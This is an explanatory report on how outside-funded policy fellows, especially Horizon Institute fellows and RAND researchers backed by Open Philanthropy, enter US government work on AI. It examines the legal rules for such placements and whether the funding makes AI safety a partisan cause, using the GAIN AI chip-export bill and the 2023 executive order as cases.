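# Philanthropy-funded policy fellows and staff as a partisan signal in Washington

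## How outside money pays for policy staff in Washington

Many of the people who advise the United States government on technology are paid by a university, scientific society, company or charity instead of the government. They are called policy fellows, and they work for a year or two in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. Since 2023 they have been part of a dispute about AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including catastrophic harm, and the policies proposed to prevent it. Reporters, senators and White House officials have pointed to who pays, places and later hires AI policy staff, and some have concluded that AI safety is a Democratic operation funded by a few donors. Defenders answer that the fellows bring skills the government lacks and work for both parties.

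To judge between those accounts, readers need to know something about how the arrangements work. The rules for a fellow in a senator's office differ a good deal from those for a professor on loan to the White House, and press reports have sometimes confused the two.

### Why offices accept staff they do not pay

The practice long predates the dispute over AI. The American Political Science Association has sent political scientists and journalists to work on congressional staffs since 1953. A typical example in technology is TechCongress, a nonprofit that pays engineers and data scientists to spend a year on Capitol Hill. Its founder, Travis Moore, was an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, when the House voted on a cybersecurity bill in 2013. Moore needed to know what counted as personally identifiable information and what it would mean for a company to anonymise data.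 Nobody he found in Congress could explain it, he recalled in TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), so he went to a tech company's lobbyist. Moore has reason to tell this story because he runs a fellowship, but fellows should still be compared with lobbyists, since an office without a fellow may end up relying on a lobbyist.

TechCongress had made 140 placements by early 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. Moore copied the design from a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to the Hill, and about two-thirds of TechCongress alumni have moved into public service or nonprofit work. Of the sixteen fellows in the newest class, eight work for Democrats and six for Republicans, going by the offices listed in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.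 The other two entries give no party. The hosts range from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, to Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican.

A fellow also costs the office nothing. House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, by a Brookings Institution count that appears in POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that places fellows of its own with both parties.)

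Agencies have also struggled to recruit people with scientific and technological expertise, according to *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Some rely heavily on borrowed staff. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Law School study, found that people on loan filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation in 2022. In 2024 even TechCongress advertised posts in the executive branch, which it said it would do only once. Its twelve-month AI Safety Fellowship offered a $190,000 stipend for work at departments such as Commerce, State or Energy. TechCongress described the programme as a stopgap that would show agencies the need to hire such experts themselves.

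### The congressional fellowship

Both chambers of Congress ban "unofficial office accounts", which means members may not accept private money or donated services for official work. Fellowships are exempt if they mainly educate the fellow. An outside body with no tie to the office recruits and pays the fellow, and the office directs the fellow's daily work. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the member may choose or approve the fellow but may not raise money for the programme.

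The educational condition conflicts with offices' desire for fellows as extra staff. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellowship must not be primarily a means of doing the office's official work. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship meets this condition, and a senator short of staff has an incentive to be lenient.

House fellows may not take on duties that directly or indirectly benefit their sponsor, other than through what the fellow learns. The House ethics manual gives the example of a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Outside-paid fellows must also follow the House code of conduct, but the Ethics Committee acknowledges that it technically cannot enforce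 House rules against people who are not House employees. It advises offices to get the fellow's agreement to behave creditably.

Senate fellows must follow the Senate's code, and those who serve full time for more than 90 days sign an agreement to do so. A fellow whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. Elsewhere, the same guidance applies this restriction to any outside entity that funds the programme. Neither wording makes clear what counts as an interest for a foundation that sells nothing but wants a particular kind of AI policy. A strict reading would bar its fellows from all AI work, including the work they were sent to do.

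The Senate and House have different disclosure rules. If a Senate fellow serves more than four weeks, the supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. Fellows who serve more than 60 days at a high rate of pay ($150,160 a year or more in 2025) also file a personal financial disclosure. The House has no comparable rule on reporting pay, as POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way that Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* pointed out.

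Compliance in the Senate has been poor. POGO examined 442 reports from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14 percent omitted the source of the income. It also checked the forms against an alumni directory from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which helps to place scientists in Congress. Only 30 percent of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms. Even a complete form has to name only the immediate payer. Forms for fellows of the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies name only the institute, not its sponsors, which include Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A missing billionaire's name is therefore not evidence that a fellow concealed it, since the form does not require it.

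One of POGO's two examples of an apparent conflict involved the American Nuclear Society, which paid $60,000 to a fellow on the committee staff of Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. The fellow worked on an energy bill that would probably have benefited the society's members. POGO did not allege that the society had used him to manipulate the bill.

### The IPA assignment

Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, sets out the eligibility rules in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Universities qualify automatically. A nonprofit qualifies if its principal functions include research, advice, education or similar services to governments or universities. An agency must certify this after reviewing the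 nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status, and other agencies may then rely on that certification. The individual must have held a career position with the home employer for at least 90 days, so a fellowship body cannot hire someone and lend her out immediately. The agency and the employer then sign a written agreement on her duties, her pay and the length of the loan. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, the loan can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more.

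The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost of an IPA assignment, depending on what is negotiated. Benjamin Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, joined the Biden White House on such an assignment. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed the university every month, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A report that an outside institution paid a White House adviser would therefore be accurate, but it could mislead readers about whose money it was.

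The U.S. Code allows a federal agency and a borrowed person's employer to decide in their agreement how that person will be supervised. Under OPM guidance, the borrowed person may lead a project and assign work, but may not rate, discipline or reward federal employees.

The ethics rules are stricter than those in Congress because federal conflict-of-interest law, which carries criminal penalties, applies to the borrowed employee, but they are narrower than critics tend to assume. One provision forbids outside pay for government work, but the Office of Government Ethics has concluded that cost-sharing under the IPA does not violate it, as Cui and colleagues explain. Another, Section 208 of the criminal code, bars the employee from taking part in any "particular matter" in which she or her home employer has a financial interest. Regulations limit that phrase to matters that focus on specific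 people or companies, or on a small identifiable class of them, which excludes broad policy choices. The provision also covers only the employer's finances, not those of the employer's donors. It would apply to a university scientist who steered a grant to her own university, but usually not to a think-tank analyst who helped write a general AI policy that one of the think tank's donors favoured.

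In one of the clearer cases, the housing department's inspector general found an "inherent conflict of interest" in 2015 after the department had put the deputy director of an industry nonprofit in charge of the division that coordinated rules for the nonprofit's members.

There is almost no public disclosure of these agreements. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reported that agencies have not had to send their agreements to OPM since 1997, and that OPM declined when GAO recommended it collect more data on the programme. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later included this gap among his complaints in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Some agencies choose to vet agreements themselves. The CDC, the federal public health agency, checks each one for conflicts before the person starts.

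Some press accounts say the IPA also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites the Act as the authority for nonprofits to pay fellows "working in Congress or in the president's administration". On the text of the law, that is right about the administration but wrong about Congress. The Act permits loans of staff to a "Federal agency", which includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not House and Senate offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" in the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the Library of Congress. Both chambers admit outside-paid fellows under their own ethics rules. Anyone who investigates a Hill fellow as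 an IPA case will therefore look for an agreement that the law didn't require, and may overlook the pay report that the Senate does require.

### The think-tank post

A fellow can also spend the year at a think tank, outside government. The fellowship's sponsor pays her, the think tank supervises her, and she writes papers and briefs officials. Because she holds no government post, she is subject to the think tank's own policies on conflicts and donors rather than the congressional rules on fellows or the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. American charities must make their annual tax returns public, but most may withhold the names of their donors. She can work on exactly the issues her sponsor cares about, which a Senate fellow may not be free to do, but she doesn't help draft government policy unless she later takes a government job.

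Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its technology policy fellowship used all three routes at once, offering placements from 2022 in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The first class had fifteen fellows, working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy announced that one of them went to the Center for Health Security, a think tank, after a job at the National Academies.

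### The donor and its grantees

Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats, including $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump. He was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and in 2025 he moved that stake into his charity. He has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns.

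Three organisations that have received money from Open Philanthropy come up repeatedly in the dispute. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) places technology fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was its initial funder, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 and had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy by 2021, almost its whole budget. RAND is a much older and larger research organisation that has long worked for the Pentagon.

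Some people have worked with more than one of these organisations. Jason Matheny founded CSET, served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, now runs RAND, and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Buchanan worked under him at CSET, and Horizon's co-founder also came from there. Any specialised policy field in Washington would have similar overlaps, but they make it easy to draw the network as a diagram with one donor at the centre.

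### From the donor to the party

A partisan signal is a fact about a cause's funders, staff or spokespeople that people take as showing which party the cause serves. One early example came before the argument over AI safety. In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, opened a review of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) after reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to pay for science staff in the Biden administration. According to COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, the money went through the Federation of American Scientists, which covered the fellows' salaries. Grassley said he was worried about transparency and conflicts of interest, but a footnote to his letter adds that Schmidt had reportedly campaigned for Barack Obama and had worn a "staff" badge at Hillary Clinton's election-night party in 2016. The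 badge is decent evidence of Schmidt's politics, but not of what the fellows did at work.

To get from a donor's politics to the conclusion that a cause belongs to a party, four things have to be true:

1. The donor favours a party.
2. The donor pays for the person.
3. The person shapes policy.
4. The policy serves the party.

The donor's partisan preference is the easiest to establish, because federal filings record most large political gifts. A fair assessment includes gifts to both sides and, where a programme has several donors, accounts for each one's share. Proving that a donor paid for someone's work requires a Senate pay report, an IPA agreement or a grant whose dates match the person's service. A grant to the person's former employer is weaker evidence, and weaker still if the government reimbursed the salary, as it did with Buchanan.

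Influence is harder to prove. Working alongside the officials who drafted an order gives a fellow the opportunity to shape it, but doesn't show that she did. Proof would require a draft she wrote, a memo that the final text follows, or testimony from colleagues, along with some reason to think the office would have acted differently without her. Donors often pick people who already think as they do, so agreement between a fellow and a donor doesn't show that the donor gave instructions. The Washington Examiner acknowledged this in its article on Buchanan.

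People tend not to ask whether a policy serves a party. Showing that it does requires evidence that one party gained by the policy and the other lost, or at least that support and opposition divided along party lines. A policy that only profits the donor would be a case of regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by a company or industry for its own benefit. That is a serious but different charge, and Republican and Democratic donors are equally capable of it. The four conditions apply in the same way to a donor who pays for staff to oppose AI rules.

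Agency placements made between January 2021 and January 2025 are poor evidence of the funder's party, because anyone who took an agency post in those years worked for a Democratic president. That would include any fellow TechCongress sent to the Commerce Department in the autumn of 2024. Congressional placements are better evidence, because both parties have offices in Congress and a programme that meant to help only one could avoid placing fellows with the other.

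## The Horizon fellows in Congress and the agencies

Horizon has sent fellows to both parties' congressional offices, so its placements can be used to test the partisan reading. It drew a burst of press attention in October 2023, when writers on the left and the right reached quite different conclusions from the same facts.

### How Horizon began and who paid for it

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon and still helps run it, got the idea while he was hiring. He had earned a doctorate in political science and worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI before joining the team that launched CSET. Applicants who understood AI often had no policy experience, which made them risky hires. It was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023 that he tried to help the technical applicants but knew of very few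 programmes to send them to.

Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a charity and didn't have a registered one, so Open Philanthropy hosted the project while he managed it. Seed money of $2.9 million supported the class of 2022. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization. Critics are therefore right that Open Philanthropy more or less created Horizon, although it is now legally independent, as Horizon says. This history doesn't establish how much the funder influences the fellows.

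Later gifts were much larger. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofits, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given millions more as a conduit for other donors. It manages donor-advised funds, which are accounts where people deposit money with a charity and later recommend who should receive it. The foundation's tax filings list the recipient of each grant, but not the person who recommended it.

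By 2024, most of Horizon's publicly visible funding came through donor-advised funds. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings, shows $7.5 million that year from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, which both manage such funds. The trust gave the purpose of its grant as "health". Those entries don't show whether the $10.9 million came from Moskovitz, other effective altruists or Republicans. Horizon says that its donors span the ideological spectrum. The Chronicle named two besides Open Philanthropy, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but gave no amounts. Horizon could settle the matter by publishing a list of its donors and the size of each gift.

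Horizon says it accepts no money from companies or governments, according to a June 2026 profile on fundsforNGOs, a website about grants. That policy would rule out a donation from Anthropic but not one from an Anthropic investor.

### How a fellow reaches an office

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for applications to its 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, interview, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need policy experience. Zwetsloot told Schneider, in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, that Horizon tries to select for ambition and a desire to serve the public, and that it accepts lawyers as well as machine-learning researchers.

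From January to March, new fellows train part time, mostly online. They study how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work in the field. Fellows then choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers, and nearly all find a place.

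Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin. Fellows receive $130,000 a year, junior fellows $78,000, and senior fellows, a level added for 2027, $190,000 or more. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that a fellowship should not pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary, and the new senior rate is slightly at odds with that principle. Still, Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work full-time in policy or government.

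The host directs the fellow's work, but Horizon has some influence earlier. It decides who becomes a fellow, who speaks to the fellows during training and which introductions to make. A fellowship program could tilt policy through those choices without ever instructing a fellow.

### What became public in October 2023

In October 2023, Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's money and the Horizon fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, summarized the main findings within days. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico), Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) and Todd Young (R-Indiana), each of whom had a fellow who worked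 on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), who was working on a plan to license AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

The four senators, two of them Republicans, all had a part in writing AI law. That should worry anyone who fears a donor's influence over legislation, but it is an odd pattern for a Democratic operation.

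According to Lazzaro, critics first complained of a conflict of interest, because the fellows' funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that new rules would affect. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics also feared that talk of long-term dangers would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would constrain technology companies.

The Chronicle raised the second point with Zwetsloot a few weeks later. He replied that fellows and their hosts set their own agendas, and he gave examples of the fellows' work, including technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia, and auditing AI tools for equity. One fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. He chose the examples himself, so they show only that some fellows worked on present problems, not how the fellows in the four Senate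 offices spent their time.

### One report, several readings

Lazzaro treated the story as one about corporate power. She discussed the fellows alongside the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022, and the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, which lifted limits on political spending by companies. She described Open Philanthropy's effort as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". She barely mentioned the political parties, except in the labels after senators' names. Her comparison with corporate lobbying is imperfect because the five companies were lobbying for themselves, while Open Philanthropy is a charity. Its main donor had invested in an AI company, so his interest was real but less direct.

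TYT (2023), a progressive online show also known as The Young Turks, made a similar criticism and went further. One commentator argued that talk of existential risk hides what AI is already doing, such as threatening workers and leading police to misidentify Black people as criminals. Another said that no outside body should place people inside the government, even with good intentions. The show also accused Open Philanthropy of using Horizon to mask the fellows' ties to it. That accusation is stronger than the evidence supports. A Senate disclosure form would have named only Horizon as the payer, but Zwetsloot described the incubation to the Chronicle, and Horizon named its fellows and their hosts on its website.

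The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, began its version with the words "left-wing billionaire-backed". It cited a finding by OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. It also cited a report by InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, that their foundations gave heavily to left-wing causes. The OpenSecrets finding is sound evidence of the donors' politics, but the article offered no evidence that the fellows shared those politics or that their work helped Democrats. It identified Rounds and Young as Republicans but did not explain why a left-wing network would want to provide them with staff.

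Unlike the others, the Daily Caller article gave Open Philanthropy's side. Mike Levine, a spokesman, said the grantmaker had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

Not everyone on the right linked the fellows to a political party. The New American, a hard-right magazine, covered the same report as a story about big technology money used to seek policies "favorable to their bottom line". Some outlets added the partisan reading, basing it solely on where Moskovitz sends his political donations, which the others had left out or thought unimportant.

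### The conflict-of-interest objection and Horizon's reply

Tim Stretton, who runs the congressional oversight work at the watchdog group POGO, made the most specific objection. He argued that fellows should not handle issues in which their funder has a policy interest. According to TYT, he said they should not draft legislation, or even educate lawmakers, on subjects where their backers could gain. The Washington Examiner later quoted him as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write new laws.

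That last phrase is too loose, because Horizon is not an AI company. But Stretton's argument doesn't depend on industry involvement. A fellow whose salary comes from a foundation might hesitate to argue against a law that the foundation wants. TYT repeated a comparison with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, saying people would object if AIPAC paid for fellows who worked on the Middle East in congressional offices. The comparison fits Open Philanthropy, which has a view on AI risk, better than it fits Horizon, which says it has none. The disagreement is largely about whether putting an independent body between the donor and the fellow does enough to limit the donor's influence.

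Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". It does not screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk, and Zwetsloot says their opinions vary. Its fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. When the Chronicle asked about fellows from large AI companies, Zwetsloot said that some former employees are quite critical of the companies they left.

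A person close to Horizon likewise told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls. This is weak evidence because the source is anonymous and friendly to the organisation. Some fellows have also published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation, which is stronger evidence that the programme does not enforce a doctrine.

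The reply is strong against the charge that donors give orders, but much weaker against the concern that the program selects people who already share the donors' views. Even if Horizon never asks applicants what they believe, people who worry about AI may be more likely to apply, and donors who share that worry may be content to fund whoever applies. Outsiders also cannot check whether Horizon follows its fundraising policy while so much of the money arrives through donor-advised funds.

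POGO's rule is also a problem because it would apply to a great many fellowships. Read strictly, it would bar POGO's own fellows from working on congressional oversight, because POGO campaigns to strengthen it. Congress would also lose technical help it needs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's case for funding the programme, quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. The Washington Examiner reports that in 2024 Cruz also complained in letters to agencies that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders.

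### Which party's offices

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner counted fifteen Horizon fellows in congressional offices, nine under Republicans and six under Democrats. The count is somewhat credible because the article was hostile to Horizon and the newspaper had no reason to flatter it.

If a coin toss had decided the party of each of the fifteen offices, Republicans would have received nine or more about 30 percent of the time, so the figures are no evidence that Horizon prefers Republicans. If Horizon had favoured Democrats by two to one, Republicans would have received nine or more only about 3 percent of the time, so the result does not fit well with a strong Democratic tilt in congressional placements.

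The sum treats each placement as independent, which is not quite right. Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023 and the Senate since January 2025, and the majority party has more committee jobs to fill. Committee placements can also be hard to classify by party. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* describes a 2025 graduate who joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee through Horizon. A Republican chairs the committee, but each party has its own staff there, so readers can't tell from the committee's name alone which party took the fellow.

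The Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind the Project 2025 plan for a second Trump presidency, has also taken Horizon fellows. Heritage chooses whom to admit and would have had little reason to accept someone it considered a Democratic operative. Horizon's 2026 call lists the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House created under Republican control. Other fellows have gone to Brookings, Carnegie and RAND.

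The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, gives the number of fellows placed since 2022 as more than 80. By July, Horizon was inviting applicants to join a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon did not break down either total by party. The fifteen fellows in the Examiner's count are less than a fifth of the 80, and many of the rest went to think tanks or agencies.

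Agency placements are better evidence of partisanship now that a Republican is president, and Horizon has kept recruiting for them. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertises a newer Horizon program that offers experienced specialists a year in federal offices working on subjects such as AI security and cybersecurity. Applications closed in July 2026, so anyone who accepted a place would be working for the Trump administration. Horizon also lists the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, among the places where its alumni have found permanent jobs.

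People who hold to the partisan reading can answer all this with a critique quoted in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, that the AI safety movement hires just enough Republicans to look bipartisan while its donors, staff and agenda stay Democratic. But the critique was about lobbyists and firms the movement had retained. A senator chooses a fellow and can send her away, and a Republican senator gains nothing by providing cover for Democrats. The critique is stronger when applied to donors, because placing a fellow at Heritage does not change Moskovitz's politics.

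A nearly even split would also suit a funder who wants influence whichever party is in power. The count is therefore strong evidence against the Daily Caller's label but only weak evidence against POGO's criticism of Horizon.

### Jim Banks and the chip bill

The office of Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, offers the clearest test of what a fellow might have done for a party. Banks hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. The bill concerned the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI, most of which come from Nvidia.

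The United States already required licences to export such chips to China. President Trump had planned to block sales of the H20, a less advanced chip that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, but dropped the plan after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against it. In August the White House announced a deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. The deal divided Congress, where, as Fortune (2025) reported, controls on AI exports had broad support.

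Banks's bill would have given American buyers priority, through a procedure described in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. A chipmaker that wanted a licence to sell to China, Russia, Venezuela or a country that hosts, or plans to host, an adversary's military or intelligence base would first have had to offer the chips to American companies. If none wanted them, the sale could go ahead, provided the foreign buyer was not getting a better price. Exporters would also have had to certify that their shipments would not lengthen the wait for American customers, according to a letter supporting the bill published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group.

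People disagreed about whether American buyers were short of chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Transformer that demand had exceeded supply since 2022, so every chip sold to China would mean one fewer for another customer. Nvidia answered that its H20 sales had no effect on the supply of its other products, and accused the bill's backers of trying to solve "a problem that does not exist".

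Support for the bill to restrict chip sales crossed party lines. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025), a law firm's summary, names Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, among the supporters. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales* lists the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons among the cosponsors. Nvidia led the opposition, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged senators to drop the measure. Senator Jim Banks's office circulated a National Review article under the heading *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), which describes the dispute accurately.

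The New York Times (2025) reported in September that Nvidia was nevertheless portraying the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and that this shocked Republicans who backed it. Banks called the measure an "America First" amendment. Nvidia was using the partisan signal against a Republican senator, and stood to make as much as $50 billion in China over the following year.

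The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington in December, and that lawmakers dropped the provision from the final text. But Banks said in March 2026 that the Commerce Department had put much of his bill into its rules for another Nvidia chip, the H200 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

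### What the fellow did

Very little is known about the fellow's own work. The Washington Examiner reported that during the fellowship, before the GAIN AI Act existed, Banks's and Warren's offices drafted letters together about Nvidia's relationship with China and its alleged role in exploiting gaps in the export rules. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

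The rest is inference, because the article places the fellow in the office at the time of the letters but does not establish that the fellow was still there when Banks's staff drafted the bill. Senate pay reports would show the fellow's employment dates, but not who wrote the letters or the bill.

The Examiner pointed to two other fellows whose Horizon profiles describe work on export controls. One supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Their work makes it more plausible that a fellow in Banks's office worked on chips, but neither of them worked for Banks.

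Banks had his own reasons to act after the H20 decision, even without a fellow. He was already a leading critic of China in Congress, and he sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) notes. A fellow might still have supplied the mechanism, such as the right of first refusal, or the technical thresholds. Punchbowl News' *Inside the Hill’s chips clashes* reported that the bill surprised much of Washington's technology world, which could have happened whether or not a fellow shaped it.

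There is no public record that the fellow argued for the chip bill or worked on it. Some people link the two solely because the bill came after the fellow arrived. The same reasoning would give better grounds for saying that Huang's visit killed the bill, since he argued against the provision in person and lawmakers dropped it the same week, though even that timing is only suggestive.

The donor may have had an interest in the bill. Effective altruists tend to favour chip controls because they fear what China's military might do with advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls. American AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, could have gained from being first in line for scarce chips. None of the leading AI developers had published a formal position on the bill when Transformer looked into it, and an Americans for Responsible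 Innovation staff member suggested that they were afraid of annoying their supplier. If a fellow did help write the bill, POGO could fairly ask whose interests it served.

It would still not be a Democratic bill. Banks, a Republican, introduced another measure on chip sales to China, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in the spring of 2026. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) lists three Democrats and two other Republicans as its cosponsors.

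## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

RAND acknowledges that its researchers helped with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, so its role is better documented than anything a fellow did in Jim Banks's office. In 2023, the year of the order, RAND received $16 million from Open Philanthropy, and RAND's president helped oversee Anthropic. People still dispute how much of the order RAND wrote and whether the order served the Democrats.

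### Matheny's route to RAND

Jason Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American intelligence agencies, and later founded CSET. He held posts in the Biden White House at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. He took over at RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny*, a profile on the OECD's AI site, and was still its president in April 2026 (RAND, 2026). He had been out of government for sixteen months when Biden signed the order.

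Matheny's critics often cite a speech he gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted him as saying there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for effective altruists, and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. He also recommended jobs with government contractors and think tanks. A former Defense Department official, whom Fox did not name, said Matheny had since carried out the plan by placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that he values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

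The speech is better evidence than the anonymous official's account because it is in Matheny's own words, and it shows that he wanted effective altruists in government. But he gave it in the first year of Donald Trump's first term, when anyone who took his advice would have gone to work for a Republican administration.

### The seat on Anthropic's trust

Matheny was one of the five initial trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it choose and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says they serve one-year terms. The company announced their names on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order.

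RAND's president, Matheny, helped govern an AI developer while RAND's researchers were advising on rules for AI developers. He had no shares that could rise in value, which weakens any charge that he stood to profit. His two roles still conflicted, and he seems to have recognised this only after the order was out. He left the trust in December 2023 to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement in the LessWrong essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

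In a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz described Matheny as a current trustee, although Matheny had left nine months earlier. Matheny was, however, a trustee on the day Biden signed the executive order.

### What Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy's connection with RAND began before Matheny arrived and did not initially involve AI. In 2014 its partner foundation, Good Ventures, gave $103,000 for a study of marijuana legalisation, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. The gifts since Matheny's arrival are far larger and total $42 million.

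Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* details the October 2023 gift and lists three from 2024. Two later gifts appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies an entry from the funder's database. The August 2024 gift has its own page, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

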